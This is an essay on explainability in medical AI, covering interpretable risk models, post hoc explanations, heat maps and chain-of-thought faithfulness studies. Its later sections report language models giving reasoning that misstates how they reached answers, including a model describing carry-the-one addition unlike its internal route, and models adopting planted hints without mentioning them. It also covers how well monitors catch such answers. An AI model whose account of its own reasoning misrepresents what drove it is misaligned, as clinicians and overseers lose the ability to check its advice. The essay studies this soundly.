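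Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of interpretable model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It works like a weighted formula with a curve in place of each weight. The model adds up the values from the curves for age, temperature and other features, plus a few terms for pairs of features. A doctor can inspect every curve. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to be protective, which the original project had missed, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Someone given only a general warning that the data reflected usual care would not have known to check those two groups.

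Doctors had to work out why asthma appeared protective, because the curves did not show the reason. Theunissen and Browning conclude that an explanation naming asthma as the main factor would have left doctors as puzzled as before, because no single item in the records represented "aggressive care". But the puzzle was useful because it led people who knew how hospitals treat asthma to ask what was wrong.

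### Patients whom the record doesn't cover

Accuracy figures describe groups, and every patient belongs to many groups. Suppose a classifier of skin lesions was right in 1,800 of 2,000 test cases (90%). It was right for 48 of the 60 patients over 80 (80%), and for 7 of the 12 in that group who were also taking drugs that suppress the immune system (58%). A doctor whose patient is 84 and takes such a drug has three success rates to choose from. The last rate comes from the patients most like hers, but with only 12 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 28% and 85%. If the patient also has a rare skin condition, the test may have included no similar cases.

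Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It affects drug trials too, but doctors can often use some knowledge of the body to judge whether a drug's effect will carry over. They have less to go on with an opaque classifier. An account of what drove the output could help, for instance by showing that the classifier relied on a feature that the patient's medication alters.

Knowing how a device works does not guarantee that it is accurate, though. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood by shining light through a finger, and this principle is well known. But developers tested it in a mostly white population, and it often overestimated oxygen levels in people with darker skin. Theunissen and Browning cite a study from late 2020 that documented the error. It was discovered by taking measurements on the relevant patients, not by understanding the mechanism better.

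A system's accuracy record can also go out of date while the system stays the same. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an algorithm from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, to predict which patients would deteriorate, though nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think using it untested was defensible when doctors knew almost nothing about the disease. They think continuing without a test was no longer defensible eight months later, when the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed.

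### Choices that depend on what the patient wants

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, contrasts the Validation View with the Explanation View. Supporters of the Validation View think a clinician may use an output if the system has met the standards applied to drugs and medical devices. Supporters of the Explanation View think the clinician also needs to know why the system produced it. Holm thinks validation is sometimes enough, but not for decisions that doctor and patient make together.

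Holm borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch. An opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removing both breasts first. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why it ranked this treatment above the others.

A patient may not need an account of the system's computation to choose between treatments. Suppose it predicts a 4% chance that her cancer will return after the removal of both breasts and a 7% chance after a smaller operation (the figures are invented). Women would differ in how much they would give up to avoid the extra three chances in a hundred, but each could decide from the two figures, the evidence behind them and what she cares about. She does need to be told what the system's ranking of treatments is designed to maximise, because a ranking based only on length of life leaves out other things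 she may care about, and how to weigh those is her decision. The designers can tell her what the ranking maximises even if the network is a black box.

Holm also observes that any conclusion about what to do for a particular patient needs premises about that patient's values, which an accurate prediction can't supply. Durán and Jongsma argue that a lack of choice, not opacity, threatens patients' autonomy. They want systems to list several suitable treatments, with the risks of each, instead of recommending only one.

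Theunissen and Browning describe a real case, though only as an anecdote. After gruelling chemotherapy had removed a friend's cancer, her doctors told her that an AI system predicted a much lower chance of recurrence if she had another round. They could not say how the system had been trained, which cancers it was best at or when it had last been evaluated, but they pressed her to have the chemotherapy. She was weighing how miserable the treatment was, which the prediction didn't cover.

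Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that a decision must fit the patient's values and that the patient must be able to see that it does. Transparency doesn't guarantee this. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, discuss the example of Hal, who learns that an AI recommended palliative care over chemotherapy largely because he likes to play badminton. This explanation may be true and still not help Hal decide. Lim and colleagues suggest that his doctor could use it to start a conversation about how much an active life matters to him, but then the conversation, rather than the explanation, would help him decide.

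### A record, an account and an argument

People on both sides of this debate use "explanation" and "trust" to refer to three different things, and a system can have one without the others. The first is a track record of accuracy. The second is a faithful account of what drove an output. The third is an argument whose premises support the conclusion and can be verified by a clinician.

Suppose a woman with diabetes takes metformin, and a language model given her notes generates a recommendation to stop it. The output cites her eGFR, a measure of kidney function, of 22 and guidelines that rule out metformin below 30. Her doctor finds a recent result of 22 in the laboratory report and the limit of 30 in the guideline. The argument is sound, and the patient should stop the drug.

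Now suppose the kidney result had no influence on the model's advice, and the model recommended stopping metformin only because her notes were in a kidney clinic's format. Patients in the training data with notes in that format had usually come off the drug. The written argument is then not a faithful account of how the model reached its advice, but it is still a good reason to stop metformin, because its claims about her kidneys and the guideline are true.

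The hidden cause matters for the next patient. A man attends the same clinic for kidney stones, and his eGFR is 80. A doctor who thought the model's first argument described how it works would expect it to leave his metformin alone, but it advises stopping his metformin too. Hatherley and colleagues make a similar point about a manager who cites lack of money when rejecting a proposal but really fears for his own role. Lack of money is a good reason to reject the proposal, but he would still reject it if the money appeared.

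Babic and colleagues base their position on the difference between motivating reasons, which moved someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An appeal judge reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without trying to discover what really moved the trial judge. Babic and colleagues want AI to be judged in the same way. They argue that a reliable model deserves trust if people can justify its use, even if nobody can explain the model. In their view, people must provide an ethical justification that weighs benefits and harms. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, a paper on Singapore's rules, likewise proposes judging tools by whether they can be justified when they can't be explained.

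Letting a machine write the arguments is risky. Lim and colleagues compare the machine to a rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. Because the rhetorician could argue convincingly for any decision, patients would have no reason to believe any particular argument.

Invented figures show how much checking an argument's premises can matter. In this example, a model is right 90% of the time and writes a convincing argument for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A convincing argument should therefore raise a doctor's confidence from 90% to only 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.080), or about 91%. If she checks the premises, and only 20% of the wrong answers come with arguments that survive the check, her confidence should rise to 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.020), or about 98%.

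Lim and colleagues think faithful accounts of what an accurate model relied on may also teach doctors some medicine. The model's track record applies to the process that produced its answers, not to an argument invented afterwards. In one of their examples, a doctor sees that a model's recommendation rests partly on her patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and discovers a genetic risk she had overlooked.

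### Should medicine use only models that people can follow?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. Her main argument, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, is that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box completely "would equal the original model" and make the black box unnecessary. An interpretable model's explanation is faithful because it is the actual process the model uses to reach its decision.

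Rudin also denies that this has to cost accuracy, and the results of Caruana and colleagues support that for hospital records. They compared AUCs on the pneumonia data and on the task of predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge:

| Model | Can a person follow it? | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
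| Curves plus pairs of features | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted decision trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The old neural networks scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this pneumonia data, which would make them roughly as accurate as the curves. On these two tasks, there is little need to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

The answer to "Can a person follow it?" in the readmission column deserves some suspicion, because that model had more than 4,000 terms and nobody reads such a model from end to end. It is easier to read for one patient at a time. For one patient with a predicted readmission risk of 93%, the largest contributions came from having had 40 hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year.

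Simple models are harder to build for images and free text. A single pixel has no medical meaning, so a radiologist would learn nothing from a curve for each pixel. Babic and colleagues point out that a simple model that performs as well as a complex one may be very difficult to find for such data, and may not exist. Rudin's proposal is therefore strongest for risk scores and offers little to a doctor using a language model.

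A less accurate interpretable system doesn't necessarily leave patients worse off. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, answers the charge of lethal prejudice by noting that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers have reason to take this into account. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time unaided. If a black box is right 92% of the time but doctors follow it in only 50% of cases, they will be right 86% of the time. If an interpretable model is right 90% of the time and they follow it in 90% of cases, they will be right 89% of the time. These figures assume that doctors are equally likely to follow each system when it is right and when it is wrong. The argument depends on how doctors behave, and no longer holds if they come to accept the black box.

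### Can an approximate explanation still be useful?

Babic and colleagues use geometry to explain why post hoc explanations fall short. LIME, a widely used method, explains a black-box model's output for one patient by fitting a linear formula to the model's behaviour for similar inputs. Like a straight line touching a curve at one point, the formula can match the model near that patient but not everywhere.

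In the pneumonia model, for example, risk was low at body temperatures between 36°C and 40°C, somewhat higher below that range, and much higher above 40.5°C. A linear explanation for a patient at 35°C might be that each extra degree lowers the risk, while one for a patient at 41°C might be that each extra degree raises it. Each is right for temperatures close to that patient's, but a doctor who applied the first explanation to the patient at 41°C would be badly misled.

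Hatherley and colleagues defend such approximations. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, such as Holm's example of the ideal gas law. An approximation can help a doctor predict how the output would change if the patient's values changed, which is a kind of understanding. It can also give her evidence for a decision she has to justify herself. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists with heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those with the black box alone.

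The comparison with the gas law needs some care because physicists know roughly when the law fails, for example at high pressure, and allow for it. A doctor looking at a heat map usually can't tell when it is misleading. Hatherley and colleagues themselves report a study in which untrained models produced reassuring explanations. Whether an explanation helps should therefore be measured for each method and task, and it can help without being faithful to the model's reasoning.

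Hatherley and colleagues also see no reason to hold software to a higher standard than human experts, whose explanations are no better. Experts' accounts of their own reasoning often don't match the process that led to their judgements, and they can be biased and encourage overconfidence, yet medicine relies on them.

This is a fair reply to anyone who would ban explanations just for being post hoc, but it doesn't show that the two kinds deserve equal trust. Lim and colleagues quote Uwe Peters, who notes that people tend to assume that those who give reasons will hold themselves to them. If a surgeon declines to operate because of a patient's weak heart, her colleagues expect her to apply the same reason next week. Doctors sometimes break such commitments, but their colleagues can then challenge them. Reasons that one program generates for another's outputs carry no such commitment, so readers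 may give them trust that only a person's reasons have earned.

### Explaining the institution instead of the output

Theunissen and Browning think a doctor most needs to know why she should rely on this system in this clinic, and that accuracy scores and post hoc explanations both leave this out. They propose an "institutional explanation" that covers what the designers meant the system to do, whose data they used, how doctors took part in the design, what the designers did about bias, and when the next audit is due. They draw a comparison with the consent form before surgery, which reassures patients only because they already trust how surgeons are trained, certified and overseen.

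With an institutional explanation, a doctor would know which patients and conditions a model's track record covers. For the pneumonia model, the most important point would have been that its predictions were based on each patient getting the care that such patients usually get. For the 84-year-old with the skin lesion, the doctor would learn that the tests included only twelve patients like her.

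A hospital can check how many patients over 80 were in the test data, what outcome the system was trained to predict and when the last audit took place. It can't check a company's statements about its commitment to fairness and its partnership with clinicians, which are easy to write fluently even if they are untrue.

The positions ask for different things:

| Position | Track record | Faithful account of the process | Checkable argument |
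|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy view | Needed, for the exact decision | Not needed | Not needed for each output |
| Computational reliabilism | Needed, with evidence that it isn't luck | Helpful | Needed before acting |
| Interpretable models only | Needed | Needed, from the model itself | Not guaranteed by the model |
| Defence of post hoc explanations | Needed | An approximation will do | The clinician makes it, with the explanation as evidence |
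| Institutional explanations | Needed, with reasons to think it applies here | Not needed | Needed, about the system as a whole |
| Explanation View | Needed | Needed for shared decisions, though it may be simplified | Needed, including the patient's values |
| Justifiability | Needed | Not needed | Needed, on ethical grounds |

A track record can be a premise in an argument that a doctor can check, which matters for systems whose outputs come without reasons. Suppose the classifier from the earlier example flags a skin lesion in the specialist clinic. The doctor can justify a biopsy on the grounds that 69% of flags there are right, a biopsy is a minor procedure, a missed melanoma can kill, and this patient is willing to have the biopsy. She can check each of these premises without knowing how the classifier works. In the screening programme, where only 8% of flags are right, the same reasoning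 might lead her to have a dermatologist look at the lesion first.

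## Does the reasoning a model displays show how it reached its answer?

In the metformin example, a language model supported its advice with a sound argument about the patient's kidney function, but the format of her notes had produced the advice. To find out how often real models do something like this, researchers change one thing at a time and check whether the stated reasoning and the answer change.

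*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions a chain of thought must meet to count as a faithful explanation. Each step must affect the answer, so replacing a step with its opposite should change the answer. The answer must depend on the steps and not on something settled beforehand. The chain must mention every critical factor, though not every calculation. The metformin argument meets none of these conditions.

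Medical researchers often assume that a model's chain of thought shows how it actually reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 relied on this assumption.

### Testing a chain from outside

The tests in use today descend from two papers of 2023: Turpin and colleagues planted biases in prompts and checked whether the chains mentioned them, while Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted the chains and checked whether the answers changed. Applied to the woman on metformin, whose eGFR is 22, the main tests would look like this:

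| What the researcher changes | In the metformin case | What to expect if the chain is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| A fact in the question | Her eGFR becomes 80 | The chain cites 80 and the advice changes |
| Evidence the chain cites | The eGFR disappears from her notes | The advice changes |
| A step in the chain | "Rules out metformin below 30" becomes "allows metformin below 30" | Later steps and the advice follow the altered step |
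| A planted hint | A line in the notes says that the right answer is to continue | The advice stays the same, or the chain mentions the line |

These tests do not require access to a model's parameters, although altering a chain of thought is harder when the vendor hides it. The results are hard to interpret because an answer can stay the same for several reasons.

### Changing a fact in the question

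In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) audited 14 language models on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions, producing about 364,000 generations. Some of their edits changed a clinical fact by turning "reports fever" into "does not report fever", swapping "mild" and "severe", or changing a patient's age or sex.

Their main measure, the Chain-Decoupling Rate, is the share of such edits after which the chain doesn't mention the new fact and the answer doesn't change. It averaged 72.9% across the 11 open models. The average excludes the three commercial models because the researchers had not stored those models' chains.

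One question was "Which drug is given to prevent acute mountain sickness?" Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, reasoned that acetazolamide prevents altitude sickness and correctly chose it. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease, in which people who live at high altitude make too many red blood cells. The model's new reasoning began with the claim that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness", and the model chose acetazolamide again. Doctors have also used acetazolamide for the chronic disease, so the answer may still be defensible, but the reasoning is about the wrong illness.

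The audit's other published rates make it possible to fill in the rest of the picture by subtraction:

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The 72.9% is weaker evidence than it looks. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that in 98.5% of them, neither the edit nor the context clearly ruled out the original answer. A model could therefore have considered every edit and kept nearly all of its answers without being wrong, so an unchanged answer is little evidence that the model ignored the edit. A reasoning chain that doesn't mention the edit is more informative, but a good answer doesn't have to mention every fact. For example, a doctor naming the bacterium behind a typical infection may have no reason to mention the patient's age.

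The 16.6% is more troubling because the answer changed but the chain never mentioned the new fact. The models ran without randomness, so the edit must have caused the change. These cases made up 85% of the changed answers (16.6 out of 19.5). Two of the 11 models produced about half of them, and one of those two did no better than guessing on the original questions.

Xu and colleagues ran two further tests that don't depend on anyone noticing an edit. They deleted, altered or reordered steps in the chains, and the median change in accuracy was about zero. They also asked nine open models to answer without writing a chain first, and the median model did about as well. These results suggest that the chains contributed little to the answers, but they would also be expected if the models had memorised the answers to many of these public exam questions.

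The researchers call such chains "decorative", meaning that the chain didn't drive the answer. They point out that this is a weaker criticism than calling a chain unfaithful. A doctor may recognise shingles at a glance and then write in the notes that the patient has a band of blisters on one side of the chest. She made the diagnosis before writing the note, but the note still reports the blisters that led her to it.

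### Removing the evidence a model cites

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models answer 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer.

In one case, a newborn girl has a small lower jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had been exposed to lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini predicted that tests would show low parathyroid hormone, which fits a genetic disorder called DiGeorge syndrome, and it cited five concepts. The answer stayed the same when the researchers removed the jaw and palate findings or the mother's substance use. Removing the heart defect changed the answer to a sign of blocked bowel,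 and removing "DiGeorge syndrome" or "hypoparathyroidism" also changed it. The model scored 0.60 because removing three of the five concepts, one at a time, changed its answer.

This example also shows that the score is fragile. DiGeorge syndrome was the model's own diagnosis, and the case as printed doesn't mention it, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. They had also reworded the question in three ways that kept every clinical detail, and one rewording changed the answer to a chromosome disorder. Because rewording alone can change the answer, a different answer after a concept is removed doesn't prove that the concept mattered.

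The study reports both rates for every model, though not side by side:

| Model | Removals that changed the answer | Harmless rewordings that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept the model had cited. Rewording changes more of the text, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that some of the 23.3% is just instability.

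Removals changed the answer less often when the original answer was correct (0.212) than when it was incorrect (0.398). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that the test shows only whether each finding was necessary, and in an easy case none of them may be. For example, if a man has crushing chest pain, a typical electrocardiogram and a high level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, a model that uses all three findings will still diagnose a heart attack when any one of them is missing. It therefore scores zero out of three. Models usually get easy cases right. On hard cases they are more often wrong and closer to choosing a different answer, so almost any change can alter the result.

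The study's results fit this explanation. Removals changed MiniMax's answer in 3.5% of trials on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones, although only 23 questions counted as hard. Models that gave the same answer on every run also scored lower, as they would if they had redundant evidence for their answers.

Large commercial models gave a similar result. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 exam questions. Each model had to explain its answer in at most five steps and support every step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time, which changed the answer in about 10% of cases.

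The paper also reports that redactions turned wrong answers right at a higher rate than they turned right answers wrong, and takes this as a sign that the explanations were unfaithful. But ChatGPT originally had only eight wrong answers and 92 right ones, so the two rates are based on very different numbers of answers. Removing the quoted evidence lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points for all three models, as one would expect if the explanations were faithful.

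### Planting a hint

Adding a hint that changes a model's answer gives firmer evidence than deleting text without changing the answer. If the model picks option A without the hint and option B with it, the hint caused the change, and a complete explanation would mention it.

Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question naming one option as correct. When that option was wrong, ChatGPT chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. Claude's explanations mentioned the added line in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

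A doctor who types such a hint herself already knows about it, so she is in more danger from one she hasn't seen, such as a mistaken diagnosis that colleagues have copied from one progress note to the next. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) tested something closer to this situation in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 questions. In one version, the sentence was a fabricated clinical claim in favour of a wrong option. In the other, it only asserted that the wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the fabricated claim and 49% of the time after the bare assertion. An assertion attributed to the patient had much less influence on its answers.

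They then checked 1,153 of the questions to see whether the output mentioned the added sentence. Two open models, DeepSeek-R1-14B and gpt-oss-120b, provide a complete chain of thought and a final response. Their chains mentioned the sentence in 81% to 98% of cases, but their final responses mentioned the bare assertion in only 27% and 7%, respectively. GPT-5.4's chain is hidden, and its responses mentioned the assertion in 13% of cases.

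These percentages include responses that mentioned the misleading sentence only to reject it. Among the GPT-5.4 responses that didn't mention the assertion, 61% had adopted the wrong answer, compared with 2% of those that didn't mention a fabricated clinical claim. A clinician reading a response would not know which kind of misleading sentence, if any, was in the record, and so could not be reassured by a response that didn't mention one.

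A further experiment shows that a chain of reasoning can carry a planted sentence's influence to the answer without mentioning the sentence. Linzmayer and Elhadad selected 40 chains from DeepSeek-R1-14B that had reached the planted answer in this way. They cut each chain off at various points, attached the first part to the original question without the planted sentence, and let the model finish. The more of the chain they kept, the more often the model gave the planted answer. When the planted sentence had offered fabricated evidence, keeping about a third of the typical chain was enough to give the planted answer a 50% chance. When it had been a bare assertion, reaching the same chance took almost three quarters of the chain.

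Some researchers dispute that leaving out a hint makes a chain unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava, cited by Barez and colleagues, warn that counting mentions can overstate the problem. A complete chain still gives a reviewer more information than the response does. Linzmayer and Elhadad had another model look for corrupted answers, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. It caught 46% of the corrupted answers when reading gpt-oss-120b's chains, and at most 18% when reading any model's responses. Those figures rose to 78% and 32% after they told it what signs to look for, but they had found those signs in the same data they tested it on.

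### When two models agree

Two models can give the same answer but cite different concepts, which matters if a clinician takes a second model's agreement as confirmation. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by an average of only 8.8%. Overlap is the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number of distinct concepts across the two, so two lists of five with one concept in common overlap by 1/9, or 11%.

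This doesn't establish that the models had different reasons. When one model answered the same question ten times, its own lists overlapped by only 3% to 13% on average. Much of the difference is probably in the wording, since "cardiac anomalies" and "overriding great vessel" could count as two concepts. Still, agreement on an answer is weak evidence of shared reasons.

Agreement between models may also be weak evidence that an answer is right. MiniMax and MedGemma agreed on 94% of the 150 questions, or about 141. MiniMax was right on only 128, so the two models must have given the same wrong answer at least 13 times. When they agreed, they were right at most 91% of the time, compared with 89% for MedGemma alone. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right more than 99% of the time when they agreed. Models trained on much the same text tend to make the same mistakes.

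### Harder questions and newer models

If reasoning chains seem to have little effect on answers because the questions are easy, they should matter more on questions that a model can't answer in one go. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this with general questions. They took chains that had led to a right answer, put an error into one step, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. For Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of trials on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems.

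The type of error doesn't explain the difference. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials on school arithmetic and in 64.5% on hard arithmetic. The automatic labels exaggerated the rate on the hard reasoning set, attributing 44% of outcomes in a random sample to the planted error, while human reviewers attributed 24%. But the reviewers' figure was still higher than the rates on the easier sets.

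Jia and Mu take this result to show that the written steps constrain the answer, but they leave open whether the steps describe the computation inside the network. The result also means that a mistake in the steps is most likely to lead to a wrong answer in the cases where a doctor most wants help.

Their models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) compares models of different sizes on a task where they can only guess if they answer without reasoning steps. The larger models relied on their steps more. On tasks that a model can solve without steps, a larger model might well rely on its steps less, because it can solve more of those tasks directly.

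*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 16 large models, some of them on medical exam questions, by deleting one sentence of the displayed reasoning at a time. Deletions changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time across 486 medical questions, compared with 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 48% for Grok-4 in its reasoning mode. Clinicians can therefore infer little about one model from another's result, even on the same questions.

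These numbers may be unreliable. Basu and Chakraborty report that Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 42% of the medical questions right, whereas Afolabi and colleagues found 89% for the same model on questions from the same exam set. Vendors also hide the raw reasoning of several of these models, so the deleted sentences must have come from the visible explanation.

Basu and Chakraborty try to answer the objection about redundant evidence, but their argument reverses an inequality, so the objection stands. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, deleting a step should change the answer at most 1/k of the time. When GPT-5.4 classified film reviews as positive or negative, deletions changed its answer 0.1% of the time. They conclude that it would need at least 1,000 separate routes, which is absurd. But if 0.001 is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1,000, and it could be as low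 as two. With two complete routes, deleting one step from one of them never changes the answer.

None of these studies covers the models that clinicians could use by late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and nearly all the medical evidence comes from multiple-choice exam questions. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviewed the tools for scoring clinical reasoning and concluded that faithfulness was the weakest part of the field. It found no established way to test faithfulness on long patient records, where a later note may overturn an earlier one and there are no answer options to choose from.

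### Models that read images

The strongest evidence that medical models use their stated reasoning comes from two small models that answer questions about scans. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) changed one clinical detail in a model's reasoning, such as a lesion's size or presence, and inserted the altered text as if the model had just written it. The answer changed to match the new detail in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma-4B. Rewording the reasoning without changing any facts altered at most 3.3% of answers, so unstable answers can't explain the result.

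When the researchers showed LLaVA-Med the same altered text as outside evidence, far fewer of its answers followed it (33.3%). A test that edits a model's reasoning and presents it back to the model as a quotation can therefore make that reasoning look much less important to the answer than it is.

The reasoning in this study was very short, though, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. One of LLaVA-Med's explanations was that the outline of the heart "appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, that sentence already contains the answer, and a model that follows it is only staying consistent with the text. Answers followed the text most reliably when the edit changed whether something was present. When the edit swapped left and right, answers followed it only 17% of the time for LLaVA-Med and 47% for MedGemma, although these figures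 come from just 29 and 38 cases. A clinician who sees the correct side in the reasoning should still check that the answer gives the same side.

Image classifiers usually come with a heat map instead of a written explanation. One common method calculates, for every pixel, how much the score for "pneumonia" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and colours the pixels with the largest effect. Another, Grad-CAM, does something similar for larger regions, using a late layer of the network.

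*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested these methods by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, so that it no longer recognised anything. A map that reflects what the network has learned should then change completely. Plain pixel maps and Grad-CAM passed, but a popular method called guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture as before, because it was mostly tracing the edges in the image. On a chest X-ray, such a map could outline the ribs and heart convincingly whatever the network had learned.

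A method that passes this check can still mislead. If a heat map highlights the left lung, the classifier may have detected fluid, a chest drain that doctors had already inserted to treat the problem, or a difference in exposure.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to determine what a network's internal numbers represent. A single number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, so they often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They then name each feature by examining the inputs that activate it.

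Tracing a computation this way can show directly that a model's account of how it reached an answer is wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the network, one route used something like a lookup table to estimate the sum, while another did addition. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

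Work on medical models has so far mostly shown what information they contain. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) examines image models trained on unlabelled scans. Ten features recovered 87.8% of the models' performance on later tasks, and a language model judged that features corresponded to single recognisable concepts. The image models appear to have learned a good deal of anatomy, but this doesn't show which features decide a particular patient's diagnosis.

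*PSF-Med* (2026) examines an actual failure, MedGemma-4B's tendency to change its answer when someone rewords the question. The researchers applied a dictionary of about 16,000 features to the layer whose activity best predicted these changes. Around 77 features were active for each word or word fragment, few enough for a person to inspect.

Naming a feature is easier than proving what it does. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) notes that most successes involve easily recognised patterns in text, and that it remains unclear whether features capture anything as abstract as reasoning. Jia and Mu could predict from Gemma's internal activity, with 86% accuracy, whether a planted error would lead to a wrong answer, but pushing the activity in the direction their predictor relied on didn't change the outcome. Similarly, a feature named "pleural effusion"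 could be easy to find in a network that reads X-rays but have no influence on its diagnosis.

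## Do explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong?

An explanation can help a doctor without being faithful to the model's reasoning, so its helpfulness needs a separate test based on her decisions. The explanation should increase her acceptance of right advice more than her acceptance of wrong advice, and ideally it should make her accept wrong advice less often.

Better accuracy alone doesn't pass this test. Suppose a doctor makes yes/no decisions with an AI, and compare an explanation that merely makes her readier to agree with one that helps her spot errors (the figures are invented):

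| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Her accuracy if the AI is right 75% of the time | Her accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 40% | 75% | 70% |
| Explanation that persuades | 90% | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Explanation that informs | 85% | 25% | 82.5% | 80% |

The persuasive explanation raises the clinician's accuracy by five points when the AI is usually right, although she is no better at telling good advice from bad. It does not improve her accuracy with the weaker AI.

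An experiment can show whether explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong only if it includes wrong advice and reports the results for right and wrong advice separately. Counts of favourable studies don't make this distinction. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 34 studies that explicitly measured the effect on clinicians' decisions. Of these, 23 reported a positive effect and one a negative effect. Only six studies assessed safety, and two of those reported a negative effect.

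### Early experiments with marked images

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays and AI predictions. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, and their heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which should have been a warning. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

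Another experiment, run in 2022, compared two kinds of explanation. Each of 220 US physicians read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six of them. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area, and others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis beside their patient's X-ray. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were right 92.8% of the time and those who saw examples 85.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. No group saw advice without an explanation, so the experiment couldn't show whether either kind was better than none.

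### Agreeing more with right and wrong advice

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, did include groups without explanations. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 prescribing cases each (3,855 decisions in total), with five drugs to choose from. Each student first divided 100 points among the drugs by how likely each seemed to be right, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right in 73% of cases, and divided the points again. Half the students also saw the model's medical reasoning. Accuracy here means the share of points on the right drug, and students earned more money for better answers.

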